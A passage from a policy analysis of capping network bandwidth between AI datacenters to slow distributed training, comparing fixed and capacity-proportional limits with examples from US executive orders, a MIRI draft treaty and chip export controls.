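The sizes of individual transfers are a better guide. Meta's checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run's full state, grew from hundreds of gigabytes to tens of terabytes within a year, according to ZenML's *High performance AI network infrastructure for distributed training at scale*. A company copies a checkpoint to another site as a backup or to move a job there. The table includes a 30-terabyte checkpoint as an example, along with the model and text dataset from Epoch AI's 10 GW design,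 at two bytes per parameter and per token.

| Transfer | Size | Time at 100 Gbit/s | Rate needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 TB | 65 seconds | 0.08 Gbit/s |
| Training checkpoint | 30 TB | 40 minutes | 2.8 Gbit/s |
| Model with 72 trillion parameters | 144 TB | 3.2 hours | 13 Gbit/s |
| Text dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens | 4,000 TB | 3.7 days | 370 Gbit/s |

A 100 Gbit/s link could carry all of these if the operator can wait, although a video dataset could be much larger. Their sizes depend on the model and the data, not on the number of chips at the site. A datacenter needs to import a model only once, however many GPUs will run it, because it can make more copies internally. Bulk transfers are therefore a much weaker reason than user traffic for a cap that grows with computing capacity.

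Splitting inference between datacenters is a harder case. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole input and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. It then uses the cache to write the answer one token at a time. Reading needs fast arithmetic and writing needs fast memory, so an operator may want different chips for each. If those chips are in different datacenters, the cache has to cross the link between them.

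*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculates how much traffic this creates. 512 H200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5 to read inputs of 32,000 tokens would send 3.8 Tbit/s, about as much as the 1 GW pair needs for joint training. Newer models store far less per token, and the same GPUs running one of them, Ring-2.5-1T, would send about 170 Gbit/s. Longer inputs take more time to process relative to the size of their cache, which lowers the rate further. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 GPUs would send about 1.8 Tbit/s. At the same rate per GPU, a 1 GW site with 700,000 H200s would send about 126 Tbit/s if it only read inputs, some 30 times what joint training needs.

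No cap could allow that use on such a scale and still prevent joint training. But the benefit to operators may be small enough to give up. In the paper's main example, 32 H200s send about 13 Gbit/s to a second cluster of 64 cheaper GPUs. The researchers measured the speed of each stage and used the results to model the whole system. The model predicted 54% more output than 96 of the cheaper GPUs would produce alone, but only about 15% more for the same money.

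Some transfers of model weights are part of training. In reinforcement learning, one group of machines generates answers with the current model while another uses the scored answers to update it, and the first group then needs the new version. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a model of about a terabyte whose successive versions differed by 20.3 gibibytes on average, or about 2%. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sends such differences from the region where it trains to the regions where it generates answers. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) tested a similar method across as many as four regions and reduced the data sent per step 79-fold for an eight-billion-parameter model. On the network, these updates look like the delivery of a finished model. An allowance for delivering the terabyte model once would permit about 50 of its updates.

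### Allowances for large transfers

A limit on speed alone works poorly for these transfers. Suppose a site imports the 144-terabyte model once a month, and the regulator permits 13 Gbit/s so that the transfer takes about a day. The site doesn't need that capacity for the other 29 days, and a developer could use it to exchange Llama's gradient every eight minutes. An allowance of 150 terabytes a month, at any speed, would let the model arrive within hours while permitting only a thirtieth as much total traffic.

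Sarbakysh and Moskvin used both kinds of rule in their prototype, which raised an alert if more than 2 gigabytes passed between the machines in any hour. Averaging a limit over a short period slows large, infrequent transfers. Lucid Computing's one-minute average permits 7.5 gigabytes per minute, so a rack would need about 13 hours to load a 6-terabyte model even if it had received nothing for a month.

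How the operator may use the allowance matters just as much. Suppose Scher and Thiergart's pod may receive one full copy of Llama every 48 hours on top of its 1 Mbit/s. If the operator can spread that volume freely, it allows 100 compressed exchanges, or one every 29 minutes. The training run they want to slow 100-fold needs one about every ten minutes, so it would slow down less than threefold. If the fast connection instead opens once, briefly, the pod gains only one useful exchange, because it has to compute between exchanges. The run would still be more than 70 times slower. The switch Scher and Thiergart propose, which opens about once every 48 hours, has this advantage over a simple volume limit.

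A regulator could restrict these links further by allowing data to flow in only one direction at a time. Delivering a model or a backup is a one-way transfer, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, whereas synchronization requires data from both sides. They also suggest that a trusted server could hold incoming weights and check them before passing them on.

Companies already do some scheduling of this kind. Meta schedules bulk transfers to control its backbone traffic, and Google designed its copying service to keep bandwidth use smooth instead of finishing each copy as fast as possible. Backups, datasets and finished models can usually wait for a scheduled time, but fresh data often has to be sent right away. So does a KV cache, because a user is waiting for the answer. In Moonshot AI's example, the first word appears after about two seconds on average. To permit split inference, a regulator would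 therefore have to raise the continuous limit.

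## Limits stated as a fixed number

A fixed limit would cap the links between AI datacenters of any size at the same number, such as 100 Gbit/s in each direction. The best argument for it is that a limit on site size is also a fixed number. A law against sites above 1 GW sets an absolute limit on the computing power in one place, and a fixed link cap sets a similar limit on a training run spread across several sites.

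The formula for the link rate shows where that ceiling lies. For two sites that train a dense model and exchange gradients at every step, it can be rearranged as

useful operations per second = 6 × tokens per batch × link rate ÷ bits per parameter

The maximum training speed does not depend on the number of chips. With a limit of 100 Gbit/s, 16 bits per parameter and the batch of 370 million tokens calculated earlier for two 1 GW sites, the joint run can perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. About 35,000 H100s deliver that at 40% of peak speed. However large the two sites are, they train together no faster than a single site of about 50 MW.

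A limit of 2 Tbit/s would raise the ceiling to about 1 GW, the size of the largest legal site in this example. A developer can use very large batches to cut the number of exchanges by up to half, so 1 Tbit/s would be safer. Both figures apply only to training that synchronizes at every step, and methods that synchronize less often raise the ceiling.

### A limit for each pair or for each site

The law must also specify whether the number applies to each pair of sites separately or to all of a site's links to other sites combined. This choice makes no difference with two sites, but with many it determines whether the limit works.

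Suppose 20 sites train together and each has a direct link to every other. They can divide the gradient into 20 shares and have each site add up one share from all the sites. Each link then carries two shares in each direction per step, one to be added up and one already summed. Together these are a tenth of a gradient, compared with a whole gradient if only two sites trained together. However, each site's total traffic in each direction rises to almost two gradients per step.

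The table applies a limit of 100 Gbit/s to runs that all use 2 GW, the same dense model, the same batch of 370 million tokens and full overlap.

| Sites in the run | Slowdown if each pair may use 100 Gbit/s | Slowdown if each site may use 100 Gbit/s in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sites of 1 GW | 41 times | 41 times |
| 20 sites of 100 MW | 4 times | 77 times |
| 200 sites of 10 MW | none | 81 times |

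With a limit on each pair, 200 small sites could together train at full speed with twice the power of the largest legal site. They would need almost 20,000 connections, but operators can run many connections over a shared network. A limit on each site's total prevents this workaround, but a site with many partners then has to divide one allowance among all of them, and that allowance also has to cover backups and other ordinary transfers.

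### The case for a single number

A fixed limit does not require anyone to count chips or agree on how to measure their speed, which can be difficult. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision by the US Bureau of Industry and Security of its rules on selling chips abroad, responds to public comments on the previous year's version. One commenter complained that the rules measured chips in operations per second without defining an operation. The Bureau agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it. Another commenter pointed out that a computer installation in China could be below a threshold when an exporter checked it and quietly grow past it later. Such an upgrade would change the legal data rate under a proportional limit but not under a fixed one.

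This advantage is limited because the link cap exists to support a limit on site size. A regulator enforcing a 1 GW limit already has to measure the power of large sites and could use the same measurements to set a proportional limit. A fixed number saves work mainly at sites too far below the size limit to need close measurement.

A fixed limit is also easier to build into the equipment. Network ports come in standard speeds such as 100, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so a regulator could allow each site a single 100 Gbit/s port for traffic to other datacenters, and inspectors would check that the site had no others. A proportional limit would often be an odd figure, such as 437 Gbit/s, and enforcing it would require a meter or software that the operator might tamper with. The regulator could avoid this by rounding the limit down to a standard speed.

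Under either form, inspectors cannot judge a cable's capacity from the fiber alone. An operator could raise a 100 Gbit/s connection's capacity about 500-fold, to the rate of a fiber pair in Meta's AI Backbone, by changing the equipment at both ends. The law would also need to define the rate precisely, even if it sounds simple. A commenter on the US chip rules asked the Bureau how to calculate a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate".

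A fixed limit could be easier to negotiate in a treaty because it would be the same for both countries, although it would be more restrictive for the one with larger datacenters. A proportional limit would allow that country faster links, and the other might object.

A fixed limit also gives operators no reason to build larger sites, or to exaggerate the size of existing ones, to get faster links. It may give them a reason to have more sites, since each new site gets its own allowance. But if an operator divided a 1 GW campus into ten legal sites, the cap would apply to the connections between them. That would make it harder to train a large model there, though it might suit an operator who only served users.

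### Small sites, large sites and changing technology

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it is loose for small sites and tight for large ones. The table shows its effect on pairs of equal sites, assuming 100-day runs with dense models, the critical batch size and full overlap. The last column uses Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of text traffic per GPU.

| Size of each site | Link rate joint training needs | Slowdown at 100 Gbit/s | Text traffic with users at each site |
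|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.12 Tbit/s | 1.2 times | 0.6 Gbit/s |
| 100 MW | 0.7 Tbit/s | 7 times | 6 Gbit/s |
| 1 GW | 4 Tbit/s | 41 times | 59 Gbit/s |
| 5 GW | 14 Tbit/s | 140 times | 300 Gbit/s |

The limit barely affects joint training across two 10 MW sites, but together they have only 20 MW, a fiftieth of what the example law allows in one place. Joint training across such small sites matters only if an operator can combine a great many of them, and a limit on each site's total prevents that. It would matter more under a law that also tried to stop small training runs.

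Under a limit of 100 Gbit/s, a 5 GW site could not even exchange text with its users. A regulator could avoid this by exempting users' traffic, but the exemption would require inspections. The size limit also helps, because if no site may exceed 1 GW, the regulator can choose a number that suits 1 GW sites. Operators who copy large amounts of fresh data between sites, or split inference between them, would still find the limit most burdensome at their largest sites.

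The right number also changes as chips and training methods improve. The ceiling in the formula is measured in operations per second, not megawatts. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a link rate that once matched a 1 GW site will match a 500 MW site, so the cap becomes stricter relative to a size limit stated in power. Training methods that need less communication make the cap looser. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification, expects bandwidth limits to slow training under present algorithms, but gives no assurance that they would if AI systems could rapidly invent new algorithms.

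A fixed limit can stay in force long after the technology has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) reprinted an existing entry for equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 80 megabytes per second, although an ordinary gigabit office connection carries 125 megabytes per second. The entry causes little trouble because it exempts the usual network controllers and requires licenses for only a few countries, but an equally outdated cap on links between datacenters would block most legitimate traffic. Lawmakers can provide for revisions, which a proportional limit would also need when training methods change.

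### The 100, 300 and 25 gigabit thresholds

Several US and treaty texts already contain fixed data rates, but none forbids a faster connection. The rates determine which machines count as one cluster, and the operator of a cluster above a certain size has to report or register it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report computing clusters that met three conditions. The machines had to be in a single datacenter and be connected, directly or through other machines in the group, by networking of over 100 Gbit/s. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. These conditions were provisional, and the order required the commerce secretary to replace them and keep the new ones up to date. President Trump revoked the order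 in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The single-datacenter condition left the kind of gap a link cap is meant to close. A company could have built two datacenters just under the computing threshold and joined them with a link of many terabits per second without having to report a cluster. It would still have had to report a large enough model, because the order set a separate threshold for training computation.

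In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). The department raised the networking threshold to over 300 Gbit/s, without explaining why, and kept the threshold for computing capacity. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one datacenter, so two sites with a fast enough link could have counted as one cluster. But the proposed text still referred to "data center networking", so a company might have argued that the term excluded long-distance links.

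Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The comment period closed in October 2024, three months before the order was revoked, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a much lower number, 25 Gbit/s, in its 2025 draft treaty. The draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft's definition, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are networked to work together, or have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between their host machines. The drafters wanted a number below the speed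 of AI hardware connections but above almost any internet connection outside a datacenter, so that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues call many of the draft's numbers best guesses that need further study.

The executive order and the Commerce proposal do not specify whether their numbers apply to each cable, each machine or the whole connection. MIRI's definition applies to the total. A link cap would also have to apply to the total, because an operator could otherwise install many cables that are each just below the limit.

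The next table shows what would happen if a regulator used these numbers to cap the whole connection between two sites, under the same training assumptions as before.

| Threshold | What it measures | Slowdown for two 100 MW sites | Slowdown for two 1 GW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s, executive order (2023) | Networking among machines in one datacenter | 7 times | 41 times |
| 300 Gbit/s, Commerce proposal (2024) | Networking among machines, with no single-datacenter condition | 2.3 times | 14 times |
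| 25 Gbit/s, MIRI draft (2025) | Total bandwidth between separate host machines | 28 times | 160 times |

With a 300 Gbit/s cap, two 100 MW sites would train together slightly slower than one of them could alone, so the cap would only just remove the benefit of linking them. With a 25 Gbit/s cap, a 1 GW site could not carry its users' text over the link. These numbers distinguish AI clusters from ordinary computers. Distinguishing joint training from ordinary traffic between large datacenters is a different task.

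### MIRI's memory threshold

In April 2026 MIRI described a weakness in its own definition. An evader could secretly collect thousands of GPUs, divide them into small groups, called nodes, of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents each, and train one model across the nodes over slow internet connections. The treaty already prohibited this, since its definition included chips networked to work together at any speed. But if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger, and the inspectors could not disprove this from the node's size or connection.

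MIRI solved this by adding a memory threshold and keeping the 25 Gbit/s figure. Lowering that figure would have brought it closer to the ordinary connections it was meant to exclude. Under the new definition, a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

Memory matters because some chips have a lot of it relative to their speed. Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of its computing speed. Measured by computing speed, the original definition let an unregistered node hold about 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, while the new one allows 16. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the largest model that fits in one unregistered node of A100s falls from about 250 billion parameters to 80 billion. An evader could still divide a larger model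 among several nodes, but the nodes would then have to exchange intermediate results as well as gradients.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and makes the evader use five times as many nodes. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried. MIRI expects that some technician would report an operation with tens of thousands of nodes to install and maintain. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) likewise recommends combining memory and computing thresholds with whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

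A link cap therefore needs to limit what operators may put at each end as well as the data rate. But MIRI faced a harder problem than limiting links between large datacenters, because inspectors may never notice a hidden network of small nodes. They can easily find a 1 GW site, and the size limit already restricts what it may contain.

### The 600-gigabyte rule for chips

The US government has tried a fixed interconnect threshold in its controls on chip exports to China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a license for chips that could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performed 300 trillion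 16-bit operations per second would score 4,800.

The transfer rate was meant to narrow the rule. EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that the government wanted to restrict only chips designed for networking in large datacenters. A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reducing either figure.

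Nvidia's A100 chip transferred exactly 600 gigabytes per second and scored 4,992 for performance. A month after the rule appeared, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese computer sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. Nvidia had reduced the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second but kept the A100's computing speed, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

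Nvidia then did the same with the more powerful H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* cites a Reuters report that the company had cut the chip's transfer rate by about half, though Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, with software it had written to make good use of their slower connections.

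In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer rate from its test for controlled chips. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The Bureau wrote in the revised rule that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. In the same rule, it told one public commenter that the transfer rate remains, but the new criteria for controlled chips do not include it. The law firm Baker McKenzie also interprets the revision as removing the rate to counter workarounds.

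Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected a new threshold, based on performance relative to chip size, to cover the A800 and H800. Removing the transfer-rate criterion would have been enough to cover both chips, because they still scored above 4,800. The new threshold addressed a different workaround, in which a buyer combines many smaller chips.

This episode shows how badly a fixed limit can work when it is close to what the technology already does. The Bureau set the limit at the A100's exact speed, so Nvidia could comply by cutting that speed by a third and still have a good training chip. A link cap could be set much further below the rate required for training. At 100 Gbit/s, two 1 GW sites would have one forty-first of the rate required for training that synchronizes at every step.

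Under the export rule, a chip just below 600 gigabytes per second was exempt from the license requirement for China, and its buyers could use any number of them together. An operator who keeps a link between datacenters just below the cap gets no similar exemption, because the law is meant to keep the link slow. The export rule also applied to each chip, so a buyer with twice as many chips had twice as much total bandwidth. In that respect it worked more like a proportional limit than a fixed one.

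The export rule added both directions together, so its 600 gigabytes per second is 2.4 Tbit/s each way. A single A100 has that much bandwidth, more than three times what two 100 MW sites need to train a model together. Chips in the same machine use this bandwidth because they often split individual calculations, which distant sites do not have to do.

Chips are easier to control than links in one way, since Nvidia fixed the A800's transfer rate before selling it. The owner of a long-distance link can install faster equipment at any time, so a regulator would have to keep checking it. Developers can also adapt to a link cap by changing their software to communicate less, as DeepSeek did with the H800. A fixed limit based on today's training methods should therefore be well below the rate at which joint training becomes useful.

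## Limits in proportion to chips, computing speed or power

Under a proportional limit, the permitted data rate grows with the site's capacity, so the law has to name a unit of capacity, such as accelerators, operations per second or megawatts. The law also needs a rule for links between sites of different sizes, but the examples here use equal sites. As with a fixed limit, the permitted rate would apply to the combined data rate of all of a site's links to other sites.

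The case for proportional limits is that larger sites need faster links to train together and also have more ordinary traffic. If both needs grow with capacity, a single ratio might suit both a 100 MW site and a 1 GW site, which no fixed limit can do.

### How traffic grows with capacity

The claim about training is roughly true, but developers with more computing power use larger batches, so ten times the computing power needs only about six times the link rate. A single ratio of link rate to computing power therefore restricts large sites less than small ones.

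The claim is also an odd reason to permit more traffic, since the cap is meant to obstruct joint training. It matters only to a lawmaker who wants to slow every joint run by about the same factor. One sensible reason to want this is that two equal sites gain nothing from training together if the link makes the run more than twice as long, whether they draw 10 MW or 1 GW each. The data rate at which this happens is higher for larger sites. A lawmaker who instead wants to keep every run slower than the largest legal site could manage alone needs a fixed cap.

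Some ordinary traffic grows with the number of chips, including users' traffic and the traffic from splitting inference between datacenters. Backups and deliveries of finished models do not, so a proportional limit would slow these transfers most at small sites. At 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt, a 10 MW site would need 13 days to import the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design, while a 1 GW site would need 3.2 hours.

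Even users' traffic is proportional to computing speed only while the model stays the same. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a site that switches to a model with twice as many active parameters produces about half as many tokens. A ratio based on today's models would become too generous if models grew, and too strict if developers learned to do the same work with smaller ones.

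### Larger links for larger operators

The main objection to a proportional limit is that it allows the most bandwidth to the most capable operators, whose joint training runs give lawmakers the most reason to worry. A company that expands its sites from 100 MW to 1 GW would also be allowed links ten times as fast.

Supporters can reply that the ratio only has to be low enough to slow training at every size. The table shows whether this holds under the assumptions used for the fixed limit: 100-day runs with dense models, the critical batch size and full overlap. The last column gives the size a single site would need to match the joint run's speed.

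| Size of each site in the pair | Slowdown at 1 Gbit/s per MW | Slowdown at 0.1 Gbit/s per MW | Single site as fast as the joint run at 0.1 Gbit/s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 12 times | 120 times | 0.2 MW |
| 100 MW | 7 times | 70 times | 3 MW |
| 1 GW | 4 times | 41 times | 50 MW |
| 5 GW | 2.8 times | 28 times | 350 MW |

The objection is strong at 1 Gbit/s per megawatt. The 5 GW pair could exchange data less often by nearly tripling its batch size, which would bring the slowdown to a factor of about 1.9. The two sites would then train slightly faster together than one could alone. Smaller pairs would still gain nothing from linking.

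At 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt, the reply holds, at least for training that synchronizes at every step. The 5 GW pair still has the fastest joint run in the table. But even with the best batch size, that run takes about 15 times as long as it would over an unrestricted link, so either site would finish much sooner alone.

However, the low ratio leaves little room for error. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that text traffic with users takes up about 60% of the allowance. Cankaya, who assumes a separate message for each token, estimates that it is more than ten times the allowance. A regulator would probably have to exempt users' traffic or require operators to package it more efficiently.

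A proportional limit has an advantage over a fixed one when an operator divides a site. If an operator splits a 1 GW campus into ten legally separate sites, their combined allowance stays the same, but each site must still send a full gradient. By the same calculation, a 2 GW run at 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt is 41 times slower across two sites and about 770 times slower across twenty.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses a similar splitting problem with absolute thresholds in proposals to monitor customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, which would expose more ordinary users to monitoring.

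### Ratios in computer engineering

Engineers have long sized connections in proportion to computing speed. A rule of thumb from the 1960s, usually credited to the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is that a balanced computer needs one bit per second of input and output for each instruction it performs per second. A much slower connection leaves the processor waiting for data, while a much faster one is often idle.

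AI hardware is far from the one-to-one ratio in Amdahl's rule. Each GB200 rack in Epoch AI's design has 72 network ports of 400 Gbit/s, or 28.8 Tbit/s in total. The rack can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 6,000 for every bit it can send. The comparison is loose because one instruction can set off many operations. Joint training between two 1 GW sites needs only one bit for about every 170 million operations that each site could perform.

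Network designers use a related ratio called oversubscription, which compares how much data machines could send with how much the next level of the network can carry. If 40 servers with 10 Gbit/s ports share a 100 Gbit/s connection to the rest of a datacenter, the ratio is 4 to 1. Designers accept this because servers rarely all send at full speed at the same time. Chips in a training run often do, yet Meta used a ratio of 7 to 1 between groups of 3,072 GPUs in the cluster it built for Llama 3.

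A proportional link cap is in effect an extreme oversubscription ratio. In Epoch AI's design, the smallest site has 44 Pbit/s of ports and two links of 6 Pbit/s each, a ratio of a little under 4 to 1. With the same racks, a limit of 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt would make the ratio about 1.5 million to 1.

Operators would therefore find a proportional limit familiar in form, but this is weak evidence that one ratio suits every site. Amdahl's rule estimates the bandwidth a machine needs to avoid waiting for data, whereas a link cap has to be low enough to slow training. Engineers also use different ratios at different levels of a network and usually provide less bandwidth per chip over longer distances.

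### Accelerators, operations or megawatts

Counting accelerators is the simplest way to measure capacity. Inspectors can walk through a site and compare serial numbers with sales records. Counting remotely is harder. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that shows which country certain chips are in, but early prototypes of such systems locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, so they could not tell which of two sites 200 kilometers apart held the chip.

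A limit based on chip count ignores the large differences in computing power between chips. An operator who replaced each large chip with four small ones would be allowed four times the bandwidth, possibly with no more computing power. Keeping obsolete chips in the racks would also raise the limit. The rule would have to define "chip" as well, since each GPU in a GB200 rack consists of two pieces of silicon in one package.

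Of the three measures, operations per second is the most closely tied to traffic, because both the gradients a site exchanges and the tokens it produces depend on how fast it computes. But manufacturers publish several speeds for the same chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in specially prepared models, doubles the rating again. Unless the law specified the number format and excluded sparsity, an operator could use the highest rating to claim four times as much bandwidth for the same chips.

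The performance score in US export law, now called total processing performance (TPP), adjusts for number formats by counting the bits in each number as well as the operations. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives a score of 15,832 for the H200, which computes as fast as the H100. The score is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The score is less reliable for a chip that gains speed only with very short numbers, because it rises even if the chip is no faster at 16-bit training.

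A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, which inspectors cannot determine by looking at it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to obtain licenses to sell chips such as the H200 to China, and it requires an independent US laboratory to check the specifications of every shipment. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no financial interest in the sale. Exporters must also report the chip's peak power consumption at full speed, so the government can calculate its operations per watt. A domestic link cap could use the same test results, though under a treaty the other country might insist on its own tests.

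Megawatts are the easiest of these measures to combine with a limit on site size, because that limit already requires measuring them. The electric utility's meter provides an independent record, but it misses off-grid power, which Epoch AI notes supplied hundreds of megawatts to the first stages of xAI's Colossus datacenter. Power use varies more when a site serves users than when it trains models, so installed capacity is a steadier basis for the limit than actual consumption.

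Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) notes that power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of datacenter efficiency, cannot be converted into operations per watt. PUE is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. If two 100 MW sites have PUEs of 1.2 and 1.5, the second has 20% less power for its equipment, but a limit proportional to total site power would allow both the same link. Some of the equipment's power also goes to memory rather than arithmetic, and the paper cites research putting memory at 25 to 40% of total datacenter power.

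A limit based on any of these measures gives operators a reason to exaggerate their capacity. Building real capacity just to gain bandwidth would be very expensive. At 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt, each additional 1 Gbit/s requires another 10 MW, which would cost about $120 million to build at Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt. By comparison, a switch that can carry 51,200 Gbit/s costs about $20,000. It would be cheaper to install dummy equipment that draws power, or to claim capacity that does not exist. At a site already at the size limit, dummy equipment would also take power away from useful chips.

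### A chip upgrade at constant power

Suppose two 1 GW sites replace their H100s with the GB200 GPUs in Epoch AI's design. Including cooling and other equipment, each GB200 uses 2.7 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for an H100, so each site goes from about 700,000 chips to 370,000. Each GB200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, two and a half times as many as an H100. Each site's efficiency therefore rises from 0.7 trillion to 0.9 trillion operations per second per watt.

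In the next table, a regulator has set each ratio to allow 100 Gbit/s before the upgrade. At that point the sites need about 4.1 Tbit/s to train together without delay, so the limit slows joint training 41-fold. After the upgrade, they need about 5.1 Tbit/s.

| Basis of the limit | Capacity of each site before and after | Rate permitted after the upgrade | Slowdown of joint training after the upgrade |
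|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 700,000 to 370,000 | 53 Gbit/s | 97 times |
| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 6.9 × 10²⁰ to 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 130 Gbit/s | 39 times |
| Megawatts | 1,000 to 1,000 | 100 Gbit/s | 51 times |

A limit based on the number of accelerators changes in the wrong direction, falling by almost half although the sites have become a third faster. It no longer covers the 59 Gbit/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate implies for text. A limit based on operations per second keeps the slowdown almost constant, while one based on megawatts becomes moderately stricter.

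The same calculation works for any upgrade that keeps the site's total power constant. If each new chip draws twice as much power, the site's total allowance under a per-chip limit falls by half. If the chips perform twice as many operations per watt, the allowance under a limit based on operations doubles. The allowance under a per-megawatt limit stays the same in both cases, although the faster site has more traffic to carry.

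The limit based on operations would work only if the law specified a number format. Nvidia's highest rating for the H100 is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Its highest for the GB200 is about 20 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. A law that referred only to "peak operations per second" would raise the permitted rate to about 270 Gbit/s and reduce the slowdown to 19 times, even though the upgrade made 16-bit training only a third faster. Epoch AI's total for its 10 GW design is equivalent to about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, roughly the 8-bit speed. Comparing that with an H100's 16-bit speed would also make the upgrade look much larger than it is.

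Operations per second are therefore the best basis in principle, provided the law defines them carefully. Megawatts are nearly as good if the regulator can revise the ratio from time to time, and they are easier to check.

### Density thresholds in export law

US export law already uses ratios to stop buyers from getting around a threshold by using many small parts. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its transfer-rate test for chips and introduced a "performance density threshold", National Law Review reported. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimeters.

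Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls apply to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, explains that a lower TPP threshold alone would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued datacenter chips. The Bureau therefore added tests for density and intended use.

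Nvidia's A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and about 826 square millimeters of silicon, for a density of 6.0. A chip half the size would have half the TPP but the same density, so the strictest controls would still apply. Those controls would not apply to a quarter-size chip, which would have a TPP of only about 1,250.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall below the new thresholds, as the A800 and H800 had fallen below the old ones. It took the large die of the H100 and disabled much of its computing capacity, which gave the H20 a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just low enough to avoid both tiers. Tang and Tran describe the H20 as the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally obtain before the change in January 2026, and cite an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200.

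The H20's low density came partly from silicon that did no computing. A datacenter operator could similarly raise a proportional link cap by filling racks with idle chips, so the law would have to count only working capacity.

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a second density to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in most AI chips. Chinese AI chip makers depended on imported HBM, and the Bureau meant the control to slow their progress. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers HBM with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of the stack or its package. Every stack then in production exceeded that figure. The Bureau chose density over total bandwidth because a chip designer could replace a few large stacks with more small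 ones at little extra cost.

An exception allows some sales of HBM with a density below 3.3 if a US or allied company tracks the stacks through packaging. Once a manufacturer combines HBM with a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply instead.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that the control is having an effect. It also reports that in the following year Chinese companies continued to obtain HBM through loopholes and bought equipment to develop their own. These are problems with the rule's scope and enforcement, and they give little reason to think that density was the wrong measure.

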